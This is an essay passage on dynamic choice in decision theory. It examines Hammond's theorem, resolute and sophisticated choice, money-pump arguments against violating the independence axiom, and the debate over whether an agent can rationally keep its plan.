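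The argument for transitivity is slightly longer. Suppose that, when choosing from pairs, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we offer it all three, it must find at least one acceptable, say A. Now suppose that it can first take B or decline it, and that if it declines, it chooses between A and C. The same three lotteries are available, so by tree equivalence A must still be an acceptable result. But by separability the agent would take only C at the later choice, because it prefers C to A, so A can't be an acceptable result. If it had found B or C acceptable instead, a similar rearrangement would produce the same contradiction.

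Hammond also proved the converse. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence, and gets the best available lottery by these preferences in every tree, then it satisfies all of the premises. Within this framework, then, the premises are exactly as strong as the conclusions. They support independence only if they are more convincing than independence itself, and Hammond hopes readers will find that they are.

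These assumptions are not enough to imply expected utility. Suppose an agent always prefers the lottery with the greater chance of the best outcome, and breaks ties by preferring the greater chance of the second-best outcome. Adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options never changes its ranking, so it satisfies independence. But no utility function fits its preferences. If the second-best outcome had more utility than the worst, a large enough chance of it would make up for losing a tiny chance of the best outcome, but this agent never accepts such a trade.

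To exclude preferences like these, Hammond adds a continuity premise about behaviour. It concerns a series of trees that differ only in their probabilities, which approach positive limits. If a move is acceptable in all the later trees, it must also be acceptable in the tree with the limiting probabilities. With this addition, the agent must maximise expected utility.

### Two meanings of "consistency" and "consequentialism"

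Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a version of the theorem for two-stage trees. They call an agent "consistent" if, in every tree, it chooses the plans whose lotteries rank highest in the same complete and transitive ranking. They call it "consequentialist" if its choice at a final choice node never depends on which tree the node belongs to. An agent with both properties maximises expected utility, provided its ranking is continuous and ranks stochastically dominant lotteries above the ones they dominate.

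Gul and Lantto credit the result to Hammond but nearly swap his two terms. They use "consequentialism" for what Hammond calls consistency, and "consistency" for Hammond's consequentialism plus the assumption that the agent ranks lotteries, which Hammond derives rather than assumes.

Their use of "consequentialism" follows Machina, who uses that name for the premise and objects to it. As Lotito explains, Machina's consequentialist treats the rest of the tree as a new tree and ignores the risks already run. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) compares Hammond's, Machina's and McClennen's definitions and introduces another pair of terms. The table shows how the terms are used.

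| Author | Choosing at a node as if the tree began there | Getting the same lotteries from equivalent trees |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Consistency | Consequentialism |
| Gul and Lantto | Consequentialism | Consistency, which also assumes a ranking |
| Machina, according to Lotito | Consequentialism | Dynamic consistency, together with reduction |
| Etchart-Vincent | Consequentialism | Dynamic consistency, together with reduction |
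| McClennen | Separability | Plan reduction, together with dynamic consistency |
| Huntley and Troffaes | Subtree perfectness | Preserving strategic equivalence |

According to Huntley and Troffaes, McClennen's separability is equivalent to subtree perfectness only for agents that also satisfy dynamic consistency. They also find two versions of consequentialism in Hammond's work. Informally, Hammond says that decisions should be valued by the lotteries they lead to, so two plans that lead to the same lottery should both be acceptable or both be unacceptable. The formal definition, which is all the proof of independence needs, restricts only the resulting lotteries, so a rule could accept one of these plans and forbid the other.

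Machina uses "separability" differently, for a property of preferences over lotteries that is close to independence. Under this property, improving what a lottery gives in one event improves the lottery, whatever it gives in the others. Outside this debate, consequentialism usually means just that a person judges an act only by its possible consequences, and *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines it this way.

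The terms still cause confusion. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote a summary that Grilo posted and Hammond called very good. It labels Hammond's consistency premise "dynamic consistency", but explains it as requiring that what you do at a choice point should not depend on how you got there, which is separability. An agent can carry out every plan it makes, and so be dynamically consistent in the usual sense, without satisfying separability.

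### McClennen's four conditions

The philosopher Edward McClennen divided the premises more finely in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he identified plan reduction and separability as implicit premises of exploitation arguments and questioned both.

Plan reduction requires an agent to rank plans only by the lotteries they yield. As Lotito explains, McClennen shows that plan reduction is equivalent to two simpler conditions. The first column of this table gives those two conditions, along with separability and dynamic consistency.

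| Condition | What it requires in the running example | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | After E, the agent judges A and B as it would in a fresh choice | A resolute agent |
| Dynamic consistency | What the agent judges best after E is what it planned at the outset | A naive agent |
| Agreement between one-shot and staged versions | The agent ranks its plans as it would if a machine were going to carry them out | A sophisticated agent |
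| Simple reduction | When a machine will carry out the plan, the agent ranks plans by their final probabilities | An agent that treats staged lotteries differently |

McClennen calls the third condition "normal-form/extensive-form coincidence". The normal form of a plan is a version that the agent can carry out with a single choice at the start.

Separability and dynamic consistency are easy to confuse because both concern what the agent judges best when it reaches a node. Dynamic consistency requires this judgement to match the agent's original plan, while separability requires it to match what the agent would judge best if the tree had started at that node, with no earlier choices or chance events.

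The four conditions divide the proof of independence into smaller steps. Suppose the agent prefers A to B in a fresh choice. Separability implies that it also judges A best after E. Dynamic consistency then requires it to plan at the outset to take A. The agreement condition implies that it would also choose A if a machine were going to carry out its plan. Simple reduction then implies that it prefers a 2/3 chance of $1M to a 1/3 chance of $3M. The agent in the running example has the opposite preference between these two gambles, so it must violate at least one of the four conditions.

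This division distinguishes naive agents from sophisticated ones, which Hammond's premises do not. Both kinds of agent take A after E, so both satisfy Hammond's consistency and violate his consequentialism. But only the naive agent abandons a plan and so violates McClennen's dynamic consistency.

Even so, authors classify the sophisticated agent differently. Etchart-Vincent describes it as keeping separability and giving up dynamic consistency, while Lotito describes it as keeping both and giving up reduction. They agree about what the agent does but define dynamic consistency differently. Etchart-Vincent requires an agent to make the same choices in a tree as it would if it decided everything before chance intervenes, which the sophisticated agent does not do. Lotito requires only that the agent follow the plan it adopted.

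### Hammond's argument from regret

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilt the theorem around an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's example, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because the new price of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Buying the radio would be a mistake he could have foreseen. By regret, Hammond means only this kind of foreseeable mistake. He excludes bad luck after a sensible gamble and feelings of regret that the agent might want to avoid for their own sake.

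The 1988 theorem derives preferences from behaviour, whereas in the 2022 paper Hammond starts with preferences between pairs of lotteries. He asks whether some rule of behaviour based on them could avoid predictable regret in every finite tree. At each node, the rule must lead to the still-available lotteries that the agent would not regret choosing. Hammond calls the preferences "prerational" if such a rule exists, even if the agent does not follow it.

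Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle applies to events whose probabilities the agent is not given. If two options differ only if a certain event occurs, the agent must rank them by what they give in that event. Under the strict form, the agent cannot treat any event as impossible. If preferences also satisfy continuity and some further conditions on how they relate across states of the world, the agent maximises expected utility using its own probabilities, which are all above zero.

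The preferences in the running example are not prerational, because the agent faces regret whatever it does after E. If it takes A, it has a 2/3 chance of $1M as seen from the outset, but it would rather have had a 1/3 chance of $3M. If it takes B, it passes up A, which it prefers when those two are the only options left.

This result will not persuade an agent that rejects separability. Hammond assumes that at each node the agent forms a plan for the rest of the tree, which may differ from its earlier plan, and carries out only the first move before it can revise the plan again. Hammond acknowledges that these plans typically conflict with each other but considers this irrelevant because actual behaviour is consistent "by construction". This construction assumes separability, since each new plan depends only on the part of the tree that remains.

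The same assumption affects what counts as regrettable. By Hammond's definition, taking B after E is a mistake because A is still available and the agent would choose A over B in a fresh choice. An agent that keeps to its plan would reject this test, because B was part of the plan with the best lottery at the outset. The 2022 paper extends the theorem and motivates it more clearly, and Grilo reports that Hammond regards the paper as an advance on the 1988 one, but it does not argue separately for separability.

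### Which premise to reject

Since the premises together imply independence, anyone who violates independence must reject at least one of them, but the theorem does not show which. Etchart-Vincent states the result for agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. If such an agent satisfies reduction and separability, it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. Someone who is sure of reduction and separability can use this result to argue against every violation of independence. Etchart-Vincent instead takes it to show that an agent can violate independence and still be dynamically consistent if it gives up reduction or separability.

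If an agent ranks complete plans by their lotteries and carries out the best one, the disputed premise is separability. Huntley and Troffaes observe that choosing this way automatically preserves strategic equivalence, because equivalent trees offer the agent the same set of lotteries. Gul and Lantto conclude from Machina's objection that if an agent only has to choose plans by some complete and transitive ranking, any such ranking will do, including one that violates independence. Hammond's proof can exclude rankings that violate independence only by assuming separability, which requires the agent to choose after E as it would have if E had never been uncertain.

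## Choosing among complete plans without assuming independence

An agent that gives up separability can choose a plan at the outset and follow it, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently later. The argument that this protects the agent from money pumps is short and does not assume independence.

### The procedure and the proof

The agent faces a finite decision tree that it knows in advance. It knows which offers it may meet and has a probability for every chance event, including whether a particular trader will turn up. It then proceeds as follows:

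1. It lists its complete plans.
2. It works out the lottery over final outcomes that each plan yields, by multiplying the probabilities along each path.
3. It ranks these lotteries by a complete and transitive preference that dislikes sure losses.
4. It adopts a plan with the best lottery and makes the choice that the plan prescribes at every node it reaches. If several plans tie for best, it picks one and doesn't switch later.

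An agent dislikes sure losses if it ranks one plan's lottery below another's whenever the first plan would leave it worse off than the second in every state of the world, even if the size of the loss varies from state to state.

Such an agent never departs from its plan, because step 4 rules that out. It also never pays for something it could have kept for free:

- A finite tree contains finitely many plans, and a complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has a top. So the agent has a best plan, P.
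- Suppose that by following P the agent pays, whatever happens, for something it could have kept. Then the tree contains another plan, Q (perhaps just "refuse every offer"), that would leave it better off in every state.
- Since the agent dislikes sure losses, it ranks Q above P. But Q was on the list, and P was the best plan on it. This is a contradiction.

The proof compares only the lotteries that complete plans produce. Independence would let the agent infer its ranking of two plans from its ranking of their parts, but the proof doesn't use that inference.

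### The two pumps again

The agent starts the naive pump with "A if E, otherwise C" and the upfront pump with "B if E, otherwise C". With every fee set at 0.05, its plans compare as follows.

| Pump | Plan | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuse the first offer | 0.50 |
| Naive | Buy B and keep it | **0.51** |
| Naive | Buy B, then buy A back | 0.425 |
| Upfront | Pay to lock in B | 0.51 |
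| Upfront | Pay nothing, then exchange B for A | 0.50 |
| Upfront | Pay nothing and keep B | **0.56** |

In the naive pump, the agent buys B and refuses to trade it back, so the 0.05 it paid got it something it didn't have before. In the upfront pump, it declines both offers and keeps a plan worth 0.56. A sophisticated agent would also have liked that plan but didn't trust itself to carry it out. The pump for the Allais choices fails too, because an agent that compares whole plans won't pay for overall chances it can get for free by refusing every offer.

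The agent will still trade if the offer is good enough. Suppose the trader adds a bonus to A in the last exchange of the upfront pump. The plan to make the exchange is then worth half the sum of 1 and the bonus, and the agent plans from the start to accept any bonus above 0.12. With a bonus of 0.10, that plan is worth only 0.55, so the agent keeps B, even though in a fresh choice it would value A with the bonus at 1.10 and B at 0.933.

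The agent's choice after E also depends on what it would have received if E had not occurred, a dependence that separability forbids. If C were $1M instead, the plan to take A would guarantee $1M and be worth 1, while the plan to take B would be worth 0.86, so the agent would take A.

Elga and Gustafsson build their pump on a related assumption, which they call Learning Elimination: once an agent has learned E, its preferences depend only on what its options give in states where E is true. For example, in a draw from 500 numbers, someone who learns that the winning number is 5 or 18 needs to compare two tickets only on what they pay for 5 and for 18. They stress that this assumption doesn't presuppose a principle like independence and is compatible with theories that reject such principles, including Buchak's. An agent that ranks complete plans can also accept it as a description of what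 it prefers after learning E, but it doesn't choose based on those preferences.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

This agent is close to the resolute chooser whom McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes the resolute chooser as someone who considers every outcome reachable in the tree, picks one worth choosing, and follows a path to it. He argues that a resolute agent "is not a robot", because it meets new opportunities to deviate as it goes along and must decide afresh at each one to carry out the plan. He therefore rejects the objection that such an agent really faces a different tree, in which each plan is a single move at the start.

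Sophisticated and resolute agents both follow the plans they adopt. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, a sophisticated agent adopts only plans it expects to be willing to carry out, while a resolute agent sticks to its plan even when it would rather do something else.

McClennen explains why the agent would comply with its plan when the time comes by treating it as a series of selves, one for each stage, with their own preferences. These selves deal with each other like strangers under sophisticated choice, but reach something like a bargain under resolute choice. McClennen's later summary of the book, in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, describes a capacity to coordinate with one's own future selves and to be guided by plans one has deliberately adopted. According to Lotito, McClennen expects people to exercise this capacity when both the earlier and the later self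 do better than they would without it.

The running example meets this condition in one tree but not in another. The table compares the sophisticated and resolute outcomes from each self's point of view, assuming E occurs.

| Tree | Earlier self: sophisticated → resolute | Later self: sophisticated → resolute |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront pump | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.883 → 0.933 |
| No trader, just a choice of A or B after E | 0.50 → 0.56 | 1 → 0.933 |

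In the upfront pump, both selves gain by cooperating. If they can't cooperate, the earlier self pays the trader, and the later self ends up with B less 0.05 instead of B in full. Without a trader, however, keeping the plan benefits only the earlier self, and the later self gives up A for nothing. Ranking complete plans requires the agent to take B in both trees. McClennen's bargain therefore supports this procedure where money is at stake, but an agent that cooperated only when every self gained would take A in the tree without a trader.

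Even in the upfront pump, the later self could take the benefit of the bargain and then choose A anyway. *Money-Pump Arguments* maintains that the trouble with resoluteness becomes apparent once someone spells it out in detail, and whether a rational agent can hold to B at that point is the main dispute about McClennen's theory. (Machina avoids the question by letting the risks already run shape what the agent prefers after E.)

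### What the proof needs besides independence

Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite list of plans has a best member, so continuity isn't needed. Reduction lets the agent treat each plan as a single lottery. Disliking sure losses is a mild form of stochastic dominance, and the rank-dependent agent satisfies it because its weighting function always rises with probability.

The proof works under a weaker assumption, that the agent finds some plan acceptable and never accepts a plan that leaves it worse off in every state than another plan would. Some agents with cyclic preferences satisfy this assumption. Rabinowicz considers an agent who prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, and would pay a small fee for each improvement. A trader offers three exchanges in turn and, if refused, repeats the same offer at the next stage. If the agent is sophisticated, it foresees that it will trade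 at every later stage whatever it does now, so it trades every time and ends up with x minus three fees.

A resolute agent with the same preferences looks at the whole set of outcomes: x, y less one fee, z less two fees, and x less three fees. If it considers any of them worth choosing from the full set, it can pick that one, and it won't pick x less three fees. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign when the agent considers at least one outcome worth choosing in this way. In a vicious cycle, it considers none of them worth choosing, so it has no plan to stick to. McClennen assumes that vicious cycles never arise.

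This is awkward for anyone who wants to drop independence but keep transitivity. If sticking to a plan protects preferences that violate independence from money pumps, it also protects some cyclic preferences, so they need an argument for transitivity that doesn't rely on money pumps.

In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden reached a still more general result. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and showed that behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Refusing every trade would keep an agent safe, but the behaviour they describe can also meet a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They had to combine this requirement with two more conditions to derive choices that follow a ranking and obey Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Invulnerability alone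 is therefore too weak to support the usual axioms, and a defender of expected utility must argue for the extra conditions directly.

LessWrong contributor Ihor Kendiukhov draws a similar conclusion from Hammond's theorem in *On The Independence Axiom*. Kendiukhov argues that dynamic consistency alone prevents exploitation, so an agent can drop separability, and independence with it, without becoming exploitable. On this view, independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps.

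The conclusion is right, but dynamic consistency alone does not establish it. A sophisticated agent carries out the plan it adopts and still pays in the upfront pump. An agent that preferred losing money could also be dynamically consistent. The resolute agent is safe because it considers every plan in the tree, ranks them by preferences that include an aversion to sure losses, and then carries out the best one.

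Kendiukhov's main example of such an agent, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, is less convincing. The idea comes from a research programme called ergodicity economics. The investor behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and evaluates money linearly when they add to it. One commenter objected that expected-utility agents also stick to their plans, so the example has to show the investor keeping to a plan that it would have rejected in a fresh choice. Kendiukhov replied to another commenter that the investor's preferences concern the process that generates wealth as well as the distribution of final wealth. But then the investor isn't ranking plans by their lotteries over final wealth, and the proof above concerns an agent that ranks them by lotteries.

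### Who can be exploited

In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz finds that every victim of these schemes is vulnerable because they decide on each offer separately instead of on the whole package.

This can happen even when all the offers arrive at once. Suppose someone gives two incompatible propositions a probability of 1/2 each, but gives only 3/4 to the claim that one or the other is true. A bookmaker sells them a bet on each proposition for half the prize, and pays them three-quarters of the prize for a bet that one or the other is true. Each bet looks fair to them, but together the three bets lose them a quarter of the prize whatever happens. Anyone who added up the bets before accepting would see this and turn them down.

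Rabinowicz concludes that exploitation arguments show only that you had better satisfy the axioms if you want to be able to decide piecemeal. There are practical reasons to want this, since joint decisions take effort and are inconvenient, and a person who makes one about the future may not be able to control what they later do. Rabinowicz therefore thinks that pumps spread over time give stronger practical reasons to satisfy an axiom than bets offered all at once. But these are reasons of convenience, and they don't show that violating the axiom is irrational in itself.

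Levi objects that money pumps spread over time don't show that anyone is irrational. At the first offer, the agent has no control over its later choices and "can only predict" them. Refusing every offer is therefore a series of options that become available at different times, never a single option that the agent passes up. Levi compares what the agent loses to a tax on its preferences. In reply, Rabinowicz changes the set-up so that the agent could decide on the whole series at the start but never considers doing so. This agent does pass up a better option, as the victim of the three bets does.

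An agent that violates independence can be defended against both versions. If it can't settle its later choice in advance, it pays, but it had no better option at the time. If it can, it chooses the plan that costs nothing. Gustafsson answers that the agent's own preferences make that plan unavailable, but this works only if a rational agent can never settle its later choices in advance.

The proof has the same limit, because it assumes that the agent would carry out any plan on its list. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz proposed a compromise called "wise choice" for agents who can't be sure of this. A wise agent chooses the best of the plans it believes it would carry out if it adopted them. In the upfront pump, a wise agent that trusts itself to keep B gets 0.56. One that doesn't trust itself pays the trader and gets 0.51, as a sophisticated agent would.

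### Offers the agent did not foresee

A plan can cover an offer that may never come. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance the trader will return after E, it treats this as a chance event and decides in advance how to respond. The difficulty is with offers it hadn't considered at all.

Suppose the agent thinks the naive pump consists of a single offer. It pays 0.05 to replace A with B, a plan worth 0.51. E occurs, and the trader unexpectedly offers to change B back to A for another 0.05. The agent's plan doesn't cover this offer. If the agent treats it as the start of a new decision tree, it compares A less 0.05, worth 0.95, with B, worth 0.933, and accepts. It has now lost money, and it would also have been 0.05 poorer if E had not occurred.

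The agent could instead ask what it would have planned if it had known about the offer from the start. Buying A back would have lowered the value of its plan from 0.51 to 0.425, so it refuses. This works here, but it requires the agent to be right about what would have happened on the other branches of the tree. If the trader would have made a different surprise offer had E not occurred, the agent is comparing the wrong lotteries.

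Losses of this kind don't count as money pumps, because the agent didn't know the offers in advance. Even a rational person can lose money to a surprise, for example by buying an umbrella minutes before a stranger starts giving them away.

Expected-utility agents still have an advantage, because by Armstrong's theorem an agent that satisfies independence is safe from weak pumps even if it judges each trade separately, without knowing which trades will follow. An agent that violates independence gets this protection only by considering the whole tree, so incomplete knowledge of the tree puts it at greater risk.

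### Which moment counts as the start

The procedure ranks plans "at the outset", so what the agent does can depend on when it starts planning. In the running example, an agent takes B if it starts planning before E, but an agent with the same preferences takes A if it first hears about the problem after E.

Moving the start further back has a similar effect. Suppose the agent had a probability q of reaching a choice between A and B, and would otherwise have got nothing. From that earlier point, planning to take A is worth q/(2 − q) and planning to take B is worth 2.8q/(4 − q), so planning to take A is better only if q is above 8/9.

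Suppose someone offers the agent A or B today, with no trader and no event E. If the agent starts planning now, it takes A. But suppose there was a one-in-four chance yesterday that the offer would fall through. If the agent plans from yesterday, it takes B, because the plan to take B was worth 0.65 then and the plan to take A was worth 0.60. Few real choices were certain to arise, so an agent that wants to plan from the beginning has to decide how far back to start.

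The proof works from any starting point, provided that the agent keeps the same one throughout the tree. An agent that buys B, takes a new starting point after E and buys A back is a naive agent. If the starting point is when the agent first learns of the problem, its choice depends on when that happens. Advocates of "updateless" choice instead judge plans from a point before the agent has learned anything.

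McClennen's cooperating selves also need a fixed starting point. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that a later self must already exist when the selves reach their agreement. This self can't literally be the future decision-maker, so Jaffray treats it as the part of the present mind that looks after that decision-maker's interests. If nobody foresaw an offer, no part of the present mind represents the decision-maker who will face it when the agreement is made.

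### The cost of comparing plans

An expected-utility agent can find the best complete plan without listing every plan. It starts at the final choices, keeps the best option at each, and works backwards. This method, called dynamic programming, relies on both dynamic consistency and separability. If the best choice at a node depends on the rest of the tree, the agent can't identify it by looking at that node alone.

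The difference grows quickly. A tree in which a coin toss and then a choice between two options repeat for four rounds has 170 choice nodes, so working backwards takes 170 comparisons. The same tree has 2³⁰ complete plans, or just over a billion, even if each plan covers only the nodes it could reach. A fifth round would raise the number of plans to 2⁶². Etchart-Vincent counts this as a practical drawback of resolute choice.

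Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looks for methods that need less computation but still protect the agent from exploitation. These methods aim only to find an undominated plan, meaning that no other plan in the tree does at least as well in every state and better in some. Jaffray gives every state a positive weight and looks for the plan with the highest weighted total of gains, which can validly be found by working backwards through the tree. Different weights produce different undominated plans, and the agent then uses its real preferences to choose among them.

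In the least demanding version, each self agrees only to avoid moves that appear solely in dominated plans. The agent deletes those moves and reasons backwards through the rest of the tree. In the upfront pump, paying is such a move, because declining and keeping B is better in every state. Without that move, the agent declines, expecting to take A if E occurs. This plan is worth only 0.50, but the agent escapes the pump because it pays nothing, and it never has to keep B against its later preference.

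This minimal commitment always prevents the agent from making a payment that is not part of any undominated plan. In larger trees, though, the agent can combine moves from several undominated plans into a dominated one. Jaffray constructs an example with eight states.

A stronger version keeps track of whole plans and lets each self veto those that would impose too large a loss on it. In the running example, the later self loses 0.067 by keeping B. If it accepts that loss, the agent gets the plan worth 0.56. Otherwise it vetoes that plan, and the agent again gets 0.50. With more selves, the vetoes may eliminate every plan on the list, and cooperation then fails. Jaffray suggests that starting with a longer list might then help, though it would require more computation.

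## Whether an agent can rationally keep to its plan

Suppose the agent in the upfront pump has turned down the trader's opening offer, and E has occurred. The trader now offers to swap the agent's B for A at no charge. The agent planned to refuse, but the risk that made refusing part of the best plan has passed. The agent prefers A, is free to take it, and will receive no more offers, so it needs a reason to stick to its plan and keep B.

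In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute agent might keep to its plan, and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. Breaking the plan changes the outcome itself on only one of these accounts, because there the agent cares about whether it has kept its plan. That account depends on what may count as an outcome.

### Acting against a present preference

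On the simplest account, the agent still prefers A when the time comes and keeps B anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational because final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so its preference for A already takes every consideration into account. The agent is therefore unlike a dieter who craves a slice of cake but, all things considered, would rather not eat it.

McClennen's defence of resoluteness starts from the idea, which Lotito traces to Hume, that a rational way of choosing gives an agent sufficient means to its ends. On this view, rationality requires a principle only if violating it leads an agent "to pursue his objectives less effectively than he could have". Separability fails this test in the upfront pump, because an agent that obeys it pays the trader and ends up 0.05 worse off in every state than an agent with the same initial ranking that keeps to its plan.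 If rationality is about achieving one's ends, it seems odd to call the worse-off agent the rational one.

Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer applies once E has occurred. At the outset, the alternative to the plan was to pay the trader and be left with B less 0.05. After E, the alternative is to take A. So although the plan served the agent's ends when the agent adopted it, taking A now serves them better.

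Both comparisons are correct, but they concern different things. McClennen compares whole ways of choosing. A sophisticated agent is never offered A, because it pays at the outset. Gustafsson compares the two choices open to an agent that has already been offered A. To defend keeping B at that point, McClennen needs the further premise that if a way of choosing is rational to adopt, the choices it leads to are also rational.

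That premise is open to doubt. A shopkeeper who is certain to prosecute every theft, whatever the cost, may lose little stock. But if someone steals on the day before the shop closes for good, prosecuting the thief may still cost more than it recovers. A critic of McClennen can likewise say that it was worth being the kind of agent that would keep to B, even though keeping to it is a mistake.

McClennen's case is also weaker when there is no trader, because keeping B then benefits only the earlier self. Whether the resolute agent does "better by its own lights" depends on which of its two rankings we use.

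### Changing the preference or losing the option

An agent could avoid acting against its preference by changing the preference. When it adopts the plan to keep B, it also comes to prefer B to A after E, although it would have preferred A without a plan.

Gustafsson's main objection distinguishes a money pump from a money-pump argument, which uses the possibility of a pump to show that certain preferences are irrational. Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". An agent that changes its preferences may keep its money, but if it had to change them to be safe, something was wrong with the preferences it started with.

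The resolute agent still ranks "B if E, otherwise C" above "A if E, otherwise C", and it would still take A over B in a fresh choice. Together, these two preferences violate independence. The agent has given up only the preference for A over B at this node. The objection succeeds if preferring A in a fresh choice commits the agent to preferring A here too, but that assumption is separability applied to preferences, which the resolute agent rejects.

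Gustafsson also objects that changing one's preferences is a separate move. The agent could decline the opening offer with or without changing its preferences. If both are possible, the decision tree should show both, and the original tree doesn't. Once the tree includes the extra move, we can suppose that making it leaves the agent worse off by 0.06 in every outcome. Declining the offer and keeping B is then worth 0.50, while paying the trader is worth 0.51, so the agent pays the trader after all.

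This objection is strong against an agent that has to do something to itself, such as undergo therapy or take a pill, before it will prefer B. It is less convincing if forming a plan is part of deciding what to do. All agents deliberate at choice nodes, and decision trees do not usually show deliberation as a separate move that lowers the agent's payoff.

The third account holds that once the agent has adopted the plan, it can no longer take A. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made plans know that they can still break them, even when they are sure they won't. If adopting a plan did remove later options, adopting it would again be an extra move missing from the original tree, and someone could charge for it.

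In the upfront pump, the fee buys the agent a way to bind itself, because accepting the opening offer leaves it with no further choices. An agent that could bind itself for free would have no reason to pay, but it would be facing a different decision tree. To defend resoluteness, one has to explain how an agent can keep B while A is still available.

### Steadfastness and ties

On the fourth account, the agent still prefers A but also has a preference about its preferences. It wants to be steadfast, or not to be someone traders exploit, and this second-order preference leads it to keep B.

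Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility apply to an agent's overall preferences, which include any concern for steadfastness strong enough to settle the choice. If the agent still prefers A once everything is included, it acts against its preference by keeping B. If it instead prefers "B, having kept to the plan" to "A, having broken it", then keeping to the plan has become part of the outcome. The second-order preference is therefore not a separate solution.

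On the fifth account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help the agent in the running example, because it prefers A after E. It could help an agent that is indifferent at that point. If u($3M) were exactly 3, the agent would value A and B equally at 1 after E, but at the outset the plan to keep B would be worth 0.60 and the plan to take A would be worth 0.50. Following the plan in a tie would give it the better lottery without making it act against any preference.

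A trader can break the tie by adding a bonus of 0.02 to A. The agent then prefers the exchange after E, and the rule no longer keeps it to the plan. Without the rule, declining the opening offer is worth only 0.51, so the agent will pay up to 0.09 to lock in B.

Even where the tie remains, Gustafsson doubts that breaking the plan would be irrational. In his example, an agent cannot compare two options. The agent adopted a plan that ends with one of them only because a plan better than the alternative was available at the time. Later, that better plan is no longer available, so the agent no longer has that reason to avoid the alternative. The rule therefore matters mainly to the debate about completeness, where it would block Gustafsson's money pump if rationality required agents to follow it.

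### Whether the preference was always about the whole plan

In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley presented Gustafsson's case to Kendiukhov as a dilemma. A resolute agent either acts against its own preferences at the moment of choice, which seems to defeat its purposes, or changes its preferences, which doesn't defend the ones it had before.

Kendiukhov called the dilemma powerful but denied that every resolute agent faces it. The investor who maximises long-run growth prefers, at every node, to carry out the strategy with the best growth over the whole sequence of bets, and never acts against that preference. On Kendiukhov's account, the investor seems to act against its preferences only if we judge each choice by its expected utility once the investor has reached that node, and rejecting independence means rejecting that way of judging.

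The investor is a poor test of this reply. When gains and losses multiply its wealth, it chooses like an expected-utility maximiser. Another commenter argued that it does so for other bets too, but Kendiukhov denied this. Whenever the investor chooses this way, it satisfies independence, so its plan never conflicts with its later preference and it avoids the dilemma.

The dilemma also does not depend on expected utility. In the running example, the agent's rank-dependent values are 1 for A and 0.933 for B, so it prefers A. Thornley's argument requires only that these values still determine the agent's preference when it faces the same two options after E.

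The reply is stronger if this agent has only ever ranked complete plans, as seen from the outset. Its value for each plan covers both the branch where E occurs and the branch where it doesn't, so learning that E has occurred changes neither value. After E, the agent still prefers the plan to take B, so it doesn't act against its preference by taking B. It would take A in a fresh choice, but only because "take A" would then be the better complete plan.

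Each side therefore has to assume something that the other rejects. Thornley and Gustafsson assume that after E, possibilities that did not come about should not affect which option the agent prefers. Kendiukhov assumes that a rational agent can keep ranking plans by everything they might have led to, including outcomes it now knows will not happen. The essay supports this with a comment by Scott Garrabrant, another LessWrong contributor, who objects that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds their observations have ruled out.

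Kendiukhov's assumption is coherent, and it answers the dilemma for an agent that really has such preferences. But it requires the agent to prefer B, which has a half chance of paying nothing, to the certain $1M from A, solely because a risk that has now passed made B part of the better plan. It also doesn't help an agent that finds after E that it prefers A, because keeping B would still go against its present preference.

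Another commenter thought it inconsistent to avoid money pumps while giving up separability, because both a money pump and a refusal to take A leave an agent with less than it could have had. But the upfront pump leaves an agent poorer in every state than if it had refused every offer, while keeping B instead of taking A gives it a half chance of ending up with $3M rather than $1M. An agent can object to sure losses without objecting to that gamble. The commenter is right, though, that after E the resolute agent passes up an option it would choose if it considered only what is still available.

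### Keeping a plan and keeping a commitment

Kendiukhov compares resolute choice to keeping a commitment that was worth making at the time but has since become burdensome. People often do this, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.

Several commenters discussed Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller stranded in the desert will get a lift to town only if the driver expects to receive $100 on arrival. Once in town, the traveller would rather keep the money. If the driver can tell that the traveller won't pay, the traveller dies in the desert, even if they value their life at $1 million. One commenter concluded that an agent that considers only future outcomes would choose, if it could, to become an agent that keeps its commitments.

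The example shows that the ability to keep commitments can be valuable to agents that satisfy independence as well as to those that violate it, since an expected-utility maximiser who would rather keep the $100 once in town is stranded too. But the driver decides by predicting what the traveller would do, whereas in the upfront pump the agent's character can't affect the probability of E, which is 2/3 whatever the agent would do afterwards. Someone can also think it rational to become a person who pays but irrational to pay once safely in town, just as a critic of McClennen can praise the resolute agent's character and condemn its choice.

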